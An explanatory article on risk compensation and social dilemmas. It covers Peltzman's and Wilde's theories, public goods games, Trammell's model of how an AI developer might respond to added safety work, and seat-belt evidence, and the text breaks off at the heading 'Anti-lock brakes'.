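# How adaptive agents respond to safety measures introduced into ongoing interactions

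## What risk compensation and social dilemmas are

A car with better brakes can stop in a shorter distance, and drivers commonly use some of the difference to follow the car ahead more closely. Psychologists and economists call it risk compensation when a safety measure makes an activity less dangerous and people respond by doing it more, faster or with less care. The response may cancel a small part of the expected safety gain or all of it, and sometimes it leaves people in more danger than before. When several people share a risk, research on social dilemmas is also relevant. In a social dilemma, each person gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates.

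Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, argued that better brakes alone would not make driving any safer, because the driver "soon learns this new zone", meaning the shorter stopping distance, and then leaves the same relative margin as before. A decade later the road-safety researcher Smeed, in a passage that Evans (1991) quotes in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, agreed that there would "nearly always be a tendency of this sort" but saw no reason why it should cancel the gain exactly. Since then, researchers have mostly disagreed about how much of the gain drivers offset. The economist Sam Peltzman and the psychologist Gerald Wilde argued for a large effect. Peltzman held in 1975 that American drivers had offset nearly all the safety gains from car-safety regulation, and Wilde held that people adjust their behavior to return to a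 target level of risk.

### Safeguards and the responses to them

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to lower the chance or size of harm, such as brakes, helmets, rules, insurance schemes, penalties and filters that stop a machine from carrying out a dangerous command. *Exposure* is how much, how fast or how boldly an agent does the risky thing. For a driver, it includes how far she drives, how fast she goes and how closely she follows the car ahead. *Risk compensation* is a rise in exposure that a safeguard causes.

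Evans objected that the name limits users to one kind of response, when the evidence shows several, and implies a knowledge of the mechanism that researchers do not have. Both objections are fair. The broader term *behavioural adaptation* addresses the first, since it covers all changes in behaviour that follow a safeguard without being its direct aim, including helpful ones. Chen and Terken (2023), in *Driving Behaviour and Changing Behaviour*, contrast it with the "engineering effect", the safety gain that the designers intended. For instance, the engineering effect of a low speed limit in a residential area is that cars slow down there. Some drivers also adapt by switching to another route, which makes the residential streets safer still but may make the other route worse.

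Drivers' response to adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down behind a slower car, is an example of helpful adaptation. In the simulator study *Driver's behavioral adaptation to Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, people kept safer gaps to the car in front when driving with the system than when driving manually. Part of this improvement came from the system itself, but the improvement was larger among people who already used such a system in their own cars, which suggests that experience with it had changed how they drove.

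*Moral hazard* is taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. A homeowner with full fire insurance has less reason to pay for a new boiler or an extra smoke alarm, since the insurer will pay for the house. Risk compensation can occur without moral hazard, because a driver who responds to better brakes by following too closely still risks being injured herself. The two often occur together, as when she also has generous collision cover.

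*Crowding out* is a fall in an agent's own safety effort or goodwill because someone has supplied a safeguard. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) looked for it in American flood insurance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency gives grants for clean-up and infrastructure repair after disasters, and they found that larger grants to a county lowered the share of households there with flood insurance. Because disasters both attract aid and change insurance buying directly, they used instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of the aid. Households' own protection could shrink in this way even if their exposure to floods stayed the same.

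### How much of the gain is lost

A little arithmetic turns these ideas into something one can estimate. Set the risk before the safeguard at 1. Suppose that the safeguard cuts the harm per unit of exposure by a fraction *e*, and that exposure then rises by a fraction *g*. The risk that remains is

(1 − *e*)(1 + *g*).

If nobody had changed their behaviour, risk would have fallen by *e*. It actually falls by 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 + *g*), which works out as *e* − (1 − *e*)*g*. The amount lost to higher exposure is therefore (1 − *e*)*g*, and dividing it by the expected gain gives the *offset share*:

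offset share = (1 − *e*)*g* / *e*.

An offset share of 0 means the whole expected gain remains, 1 means none of it does, and anything above 1 means the safeguard backfires. The gain is zero when *g* = *e*/(1 − *e*).

If new brakes cut harm per kilometre by 40% and drivers respond by driving 25% more kilometres, the remaining risk is 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 of the original. Risk therefore falls by 25% instead of the 40% the engineers expected. The offset share, which is the fraction of the expected reduction lost to the extra driving, is 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.4, or 37.5%. Drivers would have to drive 67% more kilometres to cancel the benefit.

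The same 25% response has very different consequences for weaker and stronger safeguards:

| Cut in harm per unit of exposure (*e*) | Remaining risk if exposure rises 25% | Offset share | Rise in exposure that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 112.5% of the original | 2.25 | 11% |
| 40% | 75% | 0.375 | 67% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 90% | 12.5% | 0.03 | 900% |

A very strong safeguard is thus much harder to cancel than a modest one. The bottom row may be too reassuring, though, because a stronger safeguard may well provoke a larger response, and *g* would then differ from row to row.

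The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to exposure. This is reasonable for distance driven but wrong for speed, because a car going 10% faster carries 21% more energy into a crash. In such cases, *g* must be the increase in harm that the new behaviour would have caused without the safeguard, not the increase in speed itself.

Evans used an equivalent formula. He wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + *f*) times the change engineers would expect if users behaved as before, so his *f* is the offset share with its sign reversed. He thought the evidence too uncertain for exact values, so he sorted road-safety measures by the range in which *f* seemed to fall. For protective beams inside car doors, *f* is very near zero because most drivers do not know the beams are there. For the middle range, he cites an experiment he ran with Herman in 1976, in which drivers in a stationary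 car judged the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could switch the waiting car between strong and weak acceleration. Strong acceleration alone would have added 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, so they gave up about three quarters of the extra margin. The experiment measured this margin in seconds and could not measure crashes.

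Evans classed painted pedestrian crossings among the measures that backfire. In a five-year comparison of 400 marked and 400 unmarked crossings, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians at the marked ones, relative to the number of people crossing. Evans thought the paint made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behavior justified. At the other extreme, he allowed for measures that work better than expected. He tentatively included the 55 mph limit of 1974, because American crash rates also fell on roads where the limit had not changed.

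### Social dilemmas

So far, we have considered agents who each deal only with their own risk, but one agent's choices can also endanger others. A driver who follows closely saves time only for herself, but shares the danger with the people in the car ahead. Because caution on the road partly benefits others, people tend to be less cautious than would be best for everyone.

In *Social Dilemmas*, Dawes (1980) gave the standard definition of a social dilemma as a situation in which each individual gets a higher payoff from the selfish choice than from the cooperative one, whatever the others do, but all get less if everyone is selfish than if everyone cooperates. One of his examples comes from Eugene, Oregon, where the authorities asked residents to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. One car makes no noticeable difference to the air, so each resident is better off driving, but if they all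 drive, they all breathe worse air than they would have chosen.

Experimenters study such situations with the public goods game. In CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a classroom version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide privately how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who gave nothing. A player's income in a round is what she kept plus 0.4 times the total in the project. For a player who gives all or nothing, the outcomes are these:

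| | The other three give everything | The other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| She gives 20 | 32 tokens | 8 tokens |
| She gives 0 | 44 tokens | 20 tokens |

She gets back 0.4 of each token she gives, so she always loses 0.6 on it, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. In each column she finishes with 12 more tokens by giving nothing, but if all four reason that way, they finish with 20 each instead of the 32 they could have had.

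In game theory, a *best response* is the action that leaves an agent best off, given what the others do. An *equilibrium* is a situation in which everyone is already playing a best response, so nobody can gain by changing course alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. In this game, giving nothing is the best response whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing.

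Real players are more generous than that, at least for a while. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) ran the game for ten rounds with the same numbers. Contributions sank to very low levels, and between 53 and 75 percent of players gave nothing in the final round. The rest still gave something, even though it could bring them no advantage. Dawes attributes this kind of behaviour to altruism, social norms and conscience, which influence people alongside the payoffs. Crowding out can do damage because a safeguard that weakens these motives removes a check on selfish choices.

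The *collective-risk dilemma* changes one rule, so that the group must contribute enough in total or face a chance of a loss that hits every member. Milinski, who describes the game in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, introduced it with colleagues in 2008 as a model of climate policy. Groups of students had ten rounds to collect a target sum from their own money. If a group fell short, each member had a 90% chance of losing whatever money they had left. Only half of the groups reached the target, and in those groups some members gave little and profited from the others' contributions.

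A small example shows how this differs from the public goods game. Suppose that four players have 20 tokens each and must collect 40 together, and that they care only about how many tokens they can expect to keep. If each gives 10, each is certain to keep 10. If one player gives nothing while the others give 10, the group misses the target, and she can expect to keep only a tenth of her 20 tokens, which is 2. Giving 10 is therefore her best response when the others do, so everyone giving 10 is an equilibrium. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, since no player can reach 40 alone. Which equilibrium the group reaches depends on what its members expect of each other.

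A safeguard such as a flood wall might lower the chance of loss after a missed target from 90% to 40%. A player who holds back can then expect 0.6 × 20 = 12 tokens, which is more than 10. No one will now give more than 8, and four times 8 falls short of the target. The group stops contributing, and its chance of disaster rises from zero to 40%. The players come out slightly ahead, averaging 12 tokens instead of 10, but people outside the group who would be hit by the same flood are worse off.

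### Three kinds of adaptive agent

An adaptive agent is any person, organisation or machine that changes its behaviour when its circumstances change. Agents adapt in different ways, and these differences affect when they respond to a safeguard and what triggers the response.

Some agents calculate how to respond to a safeguard. A company deciding how much flood cover to buy, for example, compares the costs and benefits under the new conditions and picks a best response. It can do so on the day it hears of the safeguard, before anyone has experience with it. Its choice depends on how effective it believes the safeguard is. If it mistakes a 10% safeguard for a 40% one and raises its exposure by a quarter, it ends up with more risk than it began with, as in the top row of the first table.

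Other agents learn from outcomes. The driver in Gibson and Crooks's example brakes a few times and finds that the car stops sooner, without calculating stopping distances. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns in a similar way. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward after them, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. If bold actions stop reducing the reward because something else catches the mistakes, training will make those actions more common, even if the program has no concept of a safeguard.

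Learning of this sort depends on feedback, and safety provides very little. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a driver whose risk of a certain accident falls from once in 100 years to once in 150. She could never detect that change from her own experience, but she notices arriving sooner on every trip.

A third group competes, so each agent's best response depends on what its rivals do. If one delivery firm buys safer vans and uses them to promise faster delivery, the other firms must speed up or lose customers, even though their own vans are no safer than before. A safeguard can therefore increase the risk to agents who do not have it. Something similar can happen without rivalry. Chen and Terken point out that drivers with electronic stability control, a system that helps to prevent skids, may take wet curves faster, and that drivers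 without the system may then copy their speed.

Most real agents adapt in more than one way. A trucking company calculates when it buys its fleet, its drivers learn on the road, and both operate in a market.

### Why it matters that the interaction is ongoing

If an agent had permanently fixed its exposure before the safeguard arrived, *g* would be zero and the engineering estimate would be right. Many estimates rely on this assumption. In the early trials of anti-lock brakes, researchers set the speed from which test drivers braked, so the trials measured the brakes well but gave the drivers no choice of speed. An agent in an ongoing interaction chooses its exposure again after learning about the safeguard.

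An adaptive agent also has habits, which usually slow its response. A driver who has kept a two-second gap for twenty years will not halve it in the first week with new brakes, so a measurement taken that week may show a safety gain that later shrinks. The agent also has expectations about the safeguard and about other people. A household that saw public money arrive after the last flood may reasonably count on it after the next. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one player's failure to contribute in a public goods game induces others to stop as well. Cooperation falls even though the payoffs are the same in every round, so a researcher who watched only the first round would greatly overestimate how well the group cooperates.

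## Estimating how much of a safety gain an agent will give back

The offset share depends on *g*, the rise in exposure, which nobody can observe before the safeguard is in place. Predicting *g* requires a theory of why agents limit their exposure, because a safeguard changes their behaviour by weakening that reason. Peltzman and Wilde proposed rival theories about drivers. Philip Trammell, an economist, later built a small mathematical model that shows when to expect a minor response and when to expect one that makes accidents more likely.

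### Peltzman's driver

In 1968 the American government issued 29 safety standards for new cars, covering features such as seat belts. In a 1975 paper on how drivers would respond, Peltzman treated safety as a good that people exchange for other things they want. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, summarises his view that a driver whose car is safer than expected will trade some of the safety for "driving intensity", which includes speed. The engineers' estimate of the safety gain is then too high because users of a safer product may be trying to maximise something other than safety, as *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* explains.

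Suppose that a driver values the first bit of intensity at 10 per unit, and that this value falls steadily to zero at 10 units. Each unit also adds 2 to her expected harm from crashes. She speeds up until the value of a little more intensity no longer exceeds the harm it adds, which happens at 8 units, where her total expected harm is 16. A safeguard then halves the harm per unit to 1. She moves up to 9 units, and her expected harm falls to 9. Engineers who assumed that she would stay at 8 units predicted a harm of 8, so they were nearly right, and the offset share is only one eighth.

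Suppose a driver with the same tastes is on a much more dangerous road, where each unit of intensity adds 8 to his expected harm. He chooses 2 units, so his expected harm is also 16. When the safeguard halves the harm per unit to 4, he moves up to 6 units and his expected harm rises to 24, which gives an offset share of 2.

Both drivers behave as Peltzman described. His theory predicts that people will give back some safety, but how much depends on their tastes and on how dangerous the activity was to begin with. His estimate of a nearly complete offset came from his data, because the theory is consistent with almost any figure.

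Peltzman's theory that drivers trade added safety for other benefits assumes they still care about crashing. *Give PrEP a chance* distinguishes this risk compensation from *disinhibition*, in which people lose their self-restraint and stop caring about the risk, as some do when drunk. The theory is little help in predicting how a drunk driver will respond to better brakes, because he may speed with or without them.

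### Wilde's target level of risk

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, made the much stronger claim that the accident rate is "ultimately dependent on one factor only", the level of risk that a population is willing to accept. He called this the target level of risk. It is the level at which people expect the greatest overall benefit from their driving, and it is above zero because a driver can only avoid all risk by staying at home. The target depends on the gains and losses people expect from risky behaviour, such as saved time and speeding fines, and from safe behaviour, such as insurance discounts and an uncomfortable seat belt.

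*Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, presents Wilde's account of how drivers' target level of risk controls the accident rate. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with this target, which is the risk they accept. If the road feels safer than their target, they drive faster or take less care, and if it feels more dangerous, they become more cautious. Their combined actions over a year produce that year's accidents, which then influence how dangerous driving seems to the survivors, who adjust again.

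Wilde compares this loop to a thermostat. Opening a window cools the room for a while, but the heating brings it back to the set temperature. Only changing the setting has a lasting effect. On this view, better brakes are like the open window. The accident rate may change while drivers learn how good the brakes are, but it will return to its old level unless something changes the risk they accept.

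Wilde gives the example of a cigarette that is half as deadly. If only concern for their health holds smokers back, they will smoke twice as much, and each smoker's risk will be the same as before. In the terms of the offset share, *e* is 50%, *g* is 100% and the whole gain is lost. Wilde also argues that fewer people will quit and more will start, so total deaths from smoking will rise. He expects people to then cut down on other unhealthy habits, leaving the overall death rate from lifestyle about the same.

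Peltzman's theory allows any offset share, whereas Wilde's predicts a long-run share of 1 for every safeguard that doesn't change people's target level of risk. Under Wilde's theory, a very strong safeguard would do no better than a weak one, because people would respond to a 90% cut in harm with a tenfold rise in exposure. Wilde applies this to accidents per hour on the road or per head of population. He accepts that better cars and roads can reduce accidents per kilometre, since drivers may use the extra safety to travel farther in the same time.

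### The objections, and Wilde's reply

In *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, Adams called risk homeostasis theory plausible but untestable, because nobody can measure a target level of risk and no index covers every kind of accident loss. He still thought that people often underestimate risk compensation.

The missing measurement is a serious problem because Wilde makes an exception for safeguards that lower the target. He can say that a new law lowered the target if it brings a lasting fall in deaths, and that it didn't if the law fails. Without a separate measurement of the target, both outcomes fit his theory. As in the cigarette example, he can also explain a lasting fall in deaths from one activity by saying that deaths might have risen somewhere else.

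McKenna (1985), in *DO SAFETY MEASURES REALLY WORK?*, listed what the theory requires. People would need to have a simple mental picture of accident risk, detect every change in it, and over time compensate completely. It would also have to be impossible to stop them from compensating. The second requirement is the hardest to believe, because drivers cannot feel small changes in their own accident risk. It is therefore unclear what would guide them back to exactly the old level.

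American road deaths per head also fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987, and by 2012 they were less than half their level when federal regulation began in the 1960s. Evans concluded in 1986 that there was no convincing evidence for risk homeostasis and "much evidence refuting it".

Wilde answered Evans in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data*. He argued that some of Evans's data were wrong or irrelevant, that others did not account for economic changes or the amount people drove, and that all of them could be interpreted in ways that fit his own theory. He added that refuting Evans's objections does not prove the theory valid. Elsewhere he pointed out that American road deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine between 1927 and 1987, while deaths per head showed no clear trend. In the ILO Encyclopaedia he attributes some of the dips in deaths per head to unemployment,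 which he thinks lowers the risk people are willing to take.

Wilde is right that the choice of denominator matters, but his reply does not defend the theory successfully, so an offset share of 1 is a poor default. A comparison that ends in 1987 misses much of the later fall in the death rate per head. A steady rate also would not show that people were aiming for one. Americans drove far more in 1987 than in 1927, but they were also richer and cars were cheaper, and only the extra driving that safety caused counts as risk compensation.

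### Trammell's model

Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, asks how a single rational agent would respond to added safety. His running example is a company deciding how powerful an AI system to deploy when an accident would cause human extinction. The same formulas would apply to anyone who gains from using a technology more boldly but risks losing everything.

The model has three quantities. *S* is the amount of safety work that other people have done. *C* (capability) is how powerful the technology is or how widely the agent uses it, so it measures exposure. Trammell measures *C* by its benefit to the agent, so each additional unit adds one unit of value. *k* is the value of going without the technology, on a scale where an accident is worth 0. A positive *k* means that the agent would rather go without the technology than have an accident.

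If there is no accident, the agent gets *C* + *k*. The chance of that, which Trammell calls survival, is

exp(−*C*/*S*).

Survival is certain when *C* is 0 and falls as *C* grows, but it falls more slowly when *S* is large. The agent's expected payoff is the chance of survival times what survival is worth:

exp(−*C*/*S*)(*C* + *k*).

To find the best *C*, take the derivative with respect to *C*:

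exp(−*C*/*S*)[1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*].

This is zero when *C* + *k* = *S*, so the agent chooses

*C* = *S* − *k*.

If *S* is no greater than *k*, the technology is too dangerous to be worth using, and the agent sets *C* to 0. Otherwise, putting the chosen *C* back into the survival formula gives

exp(−(*S* − *k*)/*S*) = exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

For any positive *k*, survival becomes less likely as *S* grows, because *k*/*S* shrinks. The table shows this for *k* = 1, along with what happens if *C* cannot go above 3 and what happens if *k* = 0.

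| Safety work (*S*) | *C* chosen, *k* = 1 | Survival, *k* = 1 | Survival, *k* = 1 and *C* at most 3 | Survival, *k* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.37 |

When *S* rises from 2 to 4 with *k* = 1, survival would rise from 0.61 to 0.78 if the agent kept *C* at 1. Instead, the agent raises *C* to 3 and survival falls to 0.47, so the offset share is about 1.8. This choice is rational for the agent, whose expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9 because the extra capability is worth more to it than the lost chance of survival. People who share the danger but gain less from the technology may well judge the tradeoff differently.

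When *k* is 0, doing without the technology is as bad as the accident. The agent then sets *C* equal to *S*, and survival is exp(−1), or 0.37, regardless of how much safety work is done. Compensation is complete, as in Wilde's theory, but here it follows from the agent's preferences, without assuming a target level of risk. In the version without a cap, safety work raises survival only when *k* is negative, meaning that doing without the technology is even worse than the accident.

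Trammell lets the agent adjust *C* to the safety work at once, whereas real agents respond after a delay, so the response may be smaller in practice than in his model. He also assumes that the agent does no safety work of its own, which may make the response look too small. An agent that did some could cut it back when others did more, and this crowding out would add to the loss.

### Safety work as a price cut

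Trammell explains the result with the example of a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If better farming makes carrots cheaper, she will probably buy more carrots, but she might buy more or fewer potatoes. In the model, capability corresponds to the carrots, and the agent gets more of it by accepting a lower chance of survival. When safety work doubles *S*, the agent can have twice as much capability at the same chance of survival, and it responds by taking more risk.

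How much more depends on *k*. At the agent's best choice, *C* + *k* equals *S*, so doubling *S* doubles *C* + *k*. If *k* is 0, *C* also doubles, which exactly cancels the safety gain. If *k* is 1 and *S* rises from 2 to 4, *C* + 1 also rises from 2 to 4, so *C* rises from 1 to 3. The danger per unit of capability has halved, but the agent now has three times as much capability.

Some safeguards do not change the proportion of its chance of survival that an agent loses by using more capability. For example, a safeguard might remove a danger that was the same at every level of use, and so raise survival by a tenth whatever *C* is. An agent already using the technology would then have no reason to change *C*. A safeguard that helps more at low levels of *C* makes the proportional loss larger, and could lead the agent to hold back further. Trammell nonetheless thinks that safeguards usually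 make the loss smaller. Survival is certain at *C* = 0 with or without the safeguard, so the improvement has to start from zero and grow with *C* over at least some range.

The result also depends on the survival formula. Trammell says that it carries over to *S*/(*C* + *S*), but there any agent with *S* above *k* gains from every further increase in *C*, so it has no best choice unless something caps *C*. Another of his formulas, 1 − *C*²/*S*, does give the agent a best choice. With *k* = 0, survival is then two thirds whatever *S* is. With *k* = 1, it falls from 0.89 at *S* = 1 to 0.75 at *S* = 16, a much milder backfire than in the table.

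### Restraint

The cap of 3 changes the table because it limits how far the agent can respond to added safety. An agent's *restraint* is the gap between what it does now and what it would do if safety were no concern. At *S* = 2, the agent chooses 1 out of a possible 3, so its restraint is 2 and it has plenty of room to respond. At *S* = 4, it reaches the cap and its restraint falls to zero, so it gives back none of any further safety gain.

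The two drivers in the earlier example differed in the same way. Each would have chosen 10 units if crashes did no harm. The driver on the ordinary road was already at 8 and gave back little of the safety gain, while the driver on the dangerous road was at 2 and gave back more than all of it.

Trammell concludes that we should expect safety work to backfire when an agent would rather forgo the activity than have the accident, and concern about safety keeps its exposure far below its ceiling. He believes that compensation is usually only partial, mainly because many agents are already close to their ceiling. Racing drivers are a likely exception because they can win by going slightly faster. He also suspects that it is unrealistic to assume the benefits of more exposure stop suddenly at the ceiling. If they tail off gradually, concern about safety will always hold an agent back a little, and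 each safety improvement will lead to at least a small increase in exposure.

### What agents believe about the safeguard

An agent responds to the safety it perceives. If it always thinks *S* is twice its true value, it chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *k* = 1, its survival is 0.22 at *S* = 2 and 0.17 at *S* = 4, compared with 0.61 and 0.47 for a well-informed agent. Overconfidence makes the agent much less likely to survive at both levels, but more safety work lowers survival for both agents.

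Survival can rise or fall if the agent misjudges the size of the improvement. Suppose an agent has *k* = 0 and safety work raises *S* from 1 to 4. If the agent judges the change correctly, survival stays at 0.37. If it believes that *S* has only reached 2, it sets *C* to 2 and survival rises to 0.61. If it believes that *S* has reached 8, it sets *C* to 8 and survival falls to 0.14. Overselling a safeguard can therefore make survival less likely than it was before the improvement.

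Safeguards often can't be added secretly, even if that might seem best. Trammell notes that a company can hardly use a new safety technique without knowing about it.

### Aircraft and heroin

Trammell tests his assumptions against two familiar cases, one of which is flying. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements therefore led to more crashes, because they made flying worthwhile. Later ones greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. Trammell attributes this reduction to low restraint, since flying as recklessly as possible would gain passengers little more than a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved by skipping the safety video. In the capped column of the table, survival also falls and then rises.

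The comparison is imperfect because it uses total crashes for the early period and crashes per flight for the later one. Safer aircraft also led people to fly more, which increased their exposure to the risk of a crash. The low-restraint explanation is convincing for how pilots fly, but it does not cover how often passengers fly.

Heroin is Trammell's example of high restraint. Fewer people use it than alcohol, although it is apparently more enjoyable, and he presumes that its danger is the reason. If heroin became as safe as alcohol, he expects that more people would eventually use it than now drink, and that it would kill more people than alcohol does. Heroin now kills fewer people than alcohol, so making it safer would increase its death toll.

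The arithmetic is sound if that many people would take up heroin, but the number is a guess. Heroin is also illegal and socially disapproved of. Trammell answers that this is largely because it is dangerous, but laws and customs might still take decades to change. Some new users would presumably also drink less, so alcohol deaths could fall as heroin deaths rose.

### Readers' objections to the model

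One of Trammell's readers doubted that AI developers hold back much, in which case greater risk-taking would do little to offset the benefits of safety work. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time but thought this could change. The same reader argued that technical safety research also helps people agree on the size of the risks, which makes the most optimistic developer less likely to press ahead alone. Trammell welcomed the point. Research that informs people about danger does more than make risks safer to take, and he thought worries about risk compensation were a reason to make sure safety research keeps informing people.

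Another reader objected that AI developers and safety researchers want much the same things and mostly disagree about the facts. Trammell suspected that their preferences do differ, but accepted that beliefs might matter more. He replied that the same reasoning holds if one side just thinks every risk is larger by the same proportion. The reasoning changes if they disagree about how much additional safety work achieves, as in the example where the agent misjudged the rise in *S*.

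A third objection was that some uses of AI carry no risk of catastrophe, whereas in the formula every *C* above 0 carries some. Trammell answered by letting *C* = 0 stand for the most capable use that is still perfectly safe. The algebra still works, but *k* becomes harder to interpret because it must include the value of all those harmless uses. A company with many profitable safe products would have a high *k* and less reason to gamble.

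### Making a rough estimate

Nobody can look up *S* or *k* for a real safeguard. The theories are still useful for deciding what to find out before adding one:

1. Will agents notice the safeguard, and how effective will they think it is? *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which invite people to drive faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which do not.
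2. What would they do if the activity were harmless? The distance from there to their present behaviour is their restraint, and it sets a limit on *g*.
3. How good is their alternative to the activity, and how many people now stay away because of the danger? A safeguard may bring them in.
4. Does it reduce harm most for bold behaviour or for cautious behaviour? Protection that improves with boldness is the kind that makes risk cheaper.
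5. What forms could the response take? Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, list changing one's behaviour within the activity, switching to another mode and avoiding the physical risk. They say that the evidence for this scheme is thin, but it works as a checklist.
6. How soon can agents respond, and do they take precautions of their own that they might drop?

Suppose a delivery company is considering automatic brakes that would cut harm per kilometre by 40% if its drivers behaved as before. Because of traffic and speed limits, the drivers could go at most 10% faster even if crashes were harmless, and they could fit at most 10% more kilometres into a shift. If harm rises with the square of speed, *g* is at most 1.21 × 1.10 − 1, or about 33%. The offset share is then at most 0.6 × 0.33 / 0.4, or about 0.5, so the company would keep at least half of the expected gain.

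That limit doesn't account for attention. Drivers who trust the brakes may start reading messages at the wheel, and neither traffic nor a speed limit will prevent this. If they also used all of the extra speed and distance, inattention would have to raise the harm by another 25% to cancel the benefit of the brakes.

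## Checking the estimate against evidence from roads and sport

An estimate like the delivery company's depends on guesses about drivers, so it needs checking against how people responded to real safeguards. Roads provide the longest record, because governments count deaths and know when each safety law began. But cautious people often choose safeguards that reckless people refuse, and more people use safeguards when conditions are dangerous. Either pattern can be mistaken for a response to the safeguard.

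### American road deaths after regulation

Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American road deaths from before the safety standards, used it to predict what the death rate would have been from 1966 to 1972 without them, and compared the prediction with the actual rate. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls that his research assistant could find no benefit from the regulation.

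The overall result combined a fall in deaths among people in cars with a rise in deaths among pedestrians, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Bolder driving would produce this pattern, because pedestrians face the extra danger without any of the protection. Later researchers therefore used deaths among people outside cars to test for risk compensation.

Peltzman's conclusion depends heavily on what the death rate would have been without regulation, which nobody could observe. If 90 people die and his model predicts 90 deaths without regulation, regulation seems useless, but if 100 would have died, it saved ten lives. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations and found them too unstable for prediction. It also found that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. When his model accounts for motorcycles separately and omits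 some of his indirect measures of driving, it shows that regulation reduced deaths.

Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, also made the milder claim that the evidence is consistent with some increase in risk-taking. That may well be true, but his data only weakly support an offset share of 1.

### Seat-belt laws

American states began to require seat belts at different times, starting with New York in December 1984, so researchers could compare states instead of relying on a single national prediction. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav used data on belt use and road deaths from all 50 states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997.

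In a simple comparison, places with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars. Some earlier researchers had taken such results as support for Peltzman. Cohen and Einav argued that people were buckling up because the roads were dangerous. They compared each state with itself over time and used seat belt laws to isolate changes in belt use that danger had not caused. In this analysis, a 10% rise in belt use reduced deaths in cars by about 1.3% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

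That second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from 2.8% fewer deaths outside cars to 2.0% more. About 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 outside them died each year, so the 10% rise would prevent about 465 deaths a year in cars and, at the upper end of that range, cause about 100 outside them. Some compensation could have gone undetected, but far too little to cancel the benefit.

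Seat belts saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the official figure was 5,536. If compensation explained the whole gap, the offset share would be between 0.46 and 0.73. However, cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, and belts save fewer of their lives because they crash less often. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* allows for this and finds that deaths fell about as much as expected. Evans's range for the feedback from belt laws corresponds to an offset share between −0.2 and 0.1, where a negative value means that people drove more carefully.

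Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9%. Their main models again showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars. Some alternative versions showed an increase in those deaths, including several that gave more weight to populous states, so a small response remains possible.

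### What happens when non-users buckle up

ISHN, a magazine for workplace-safety professionals, describes a Dutch experiment that tested whether the same person drives differently with a seat belt on, which death counts cannot show. People who did not usually wear a belt buckled up at the experimenter's request and drove on real roads. With the belt on, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely, changed lanes at higher speeds and braked later.

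These are the people whom a belt law has to persuade or compel, so the result is cause for concern. But it may partly reflect the novelty of wearing a belt. An earlier go-kart experiment by Fredrick Streff and a colleague supports this explanation. In it, 56 people drove round a small clay track in two phases of 15 trials. People who wore a belt throughout drove no faster than people who never wore one. Those who started without a belt and then put one on felt safer, and they drove faster than those who had worn one all along. Those who took their belts off felt less safe but didn't slow down.

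The go-kart drivers sped up when they gained protection, but people who had it from the start did not drive any faster. If the same is true on roads, part of the response to a new safeguard may disappear as people get used to it. But a go-kart track is a limited guide to roads, because a crash there does little harm and drivers gain nothing by arriving early.

A Canadian study examined how drivers responded to an actual belt law. When Newfoundland began enforcing its law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, while it hardly changed in neighbouring Nova Scotia, which had no belt law. Observers in both provinces recorded speeds, following distances, behaviour at amber lights and left turns in front of oncoming traffic. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways. Because the observers measured traffic as a whole, they could have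 missed a small reaction among new belt users. But about 60% of drivers had started wearing belts, so a large reaction should have been visible. This evidence should count for more than the Dutch experiment when predicting the effect of a belt law.

### Anti-lock brakes

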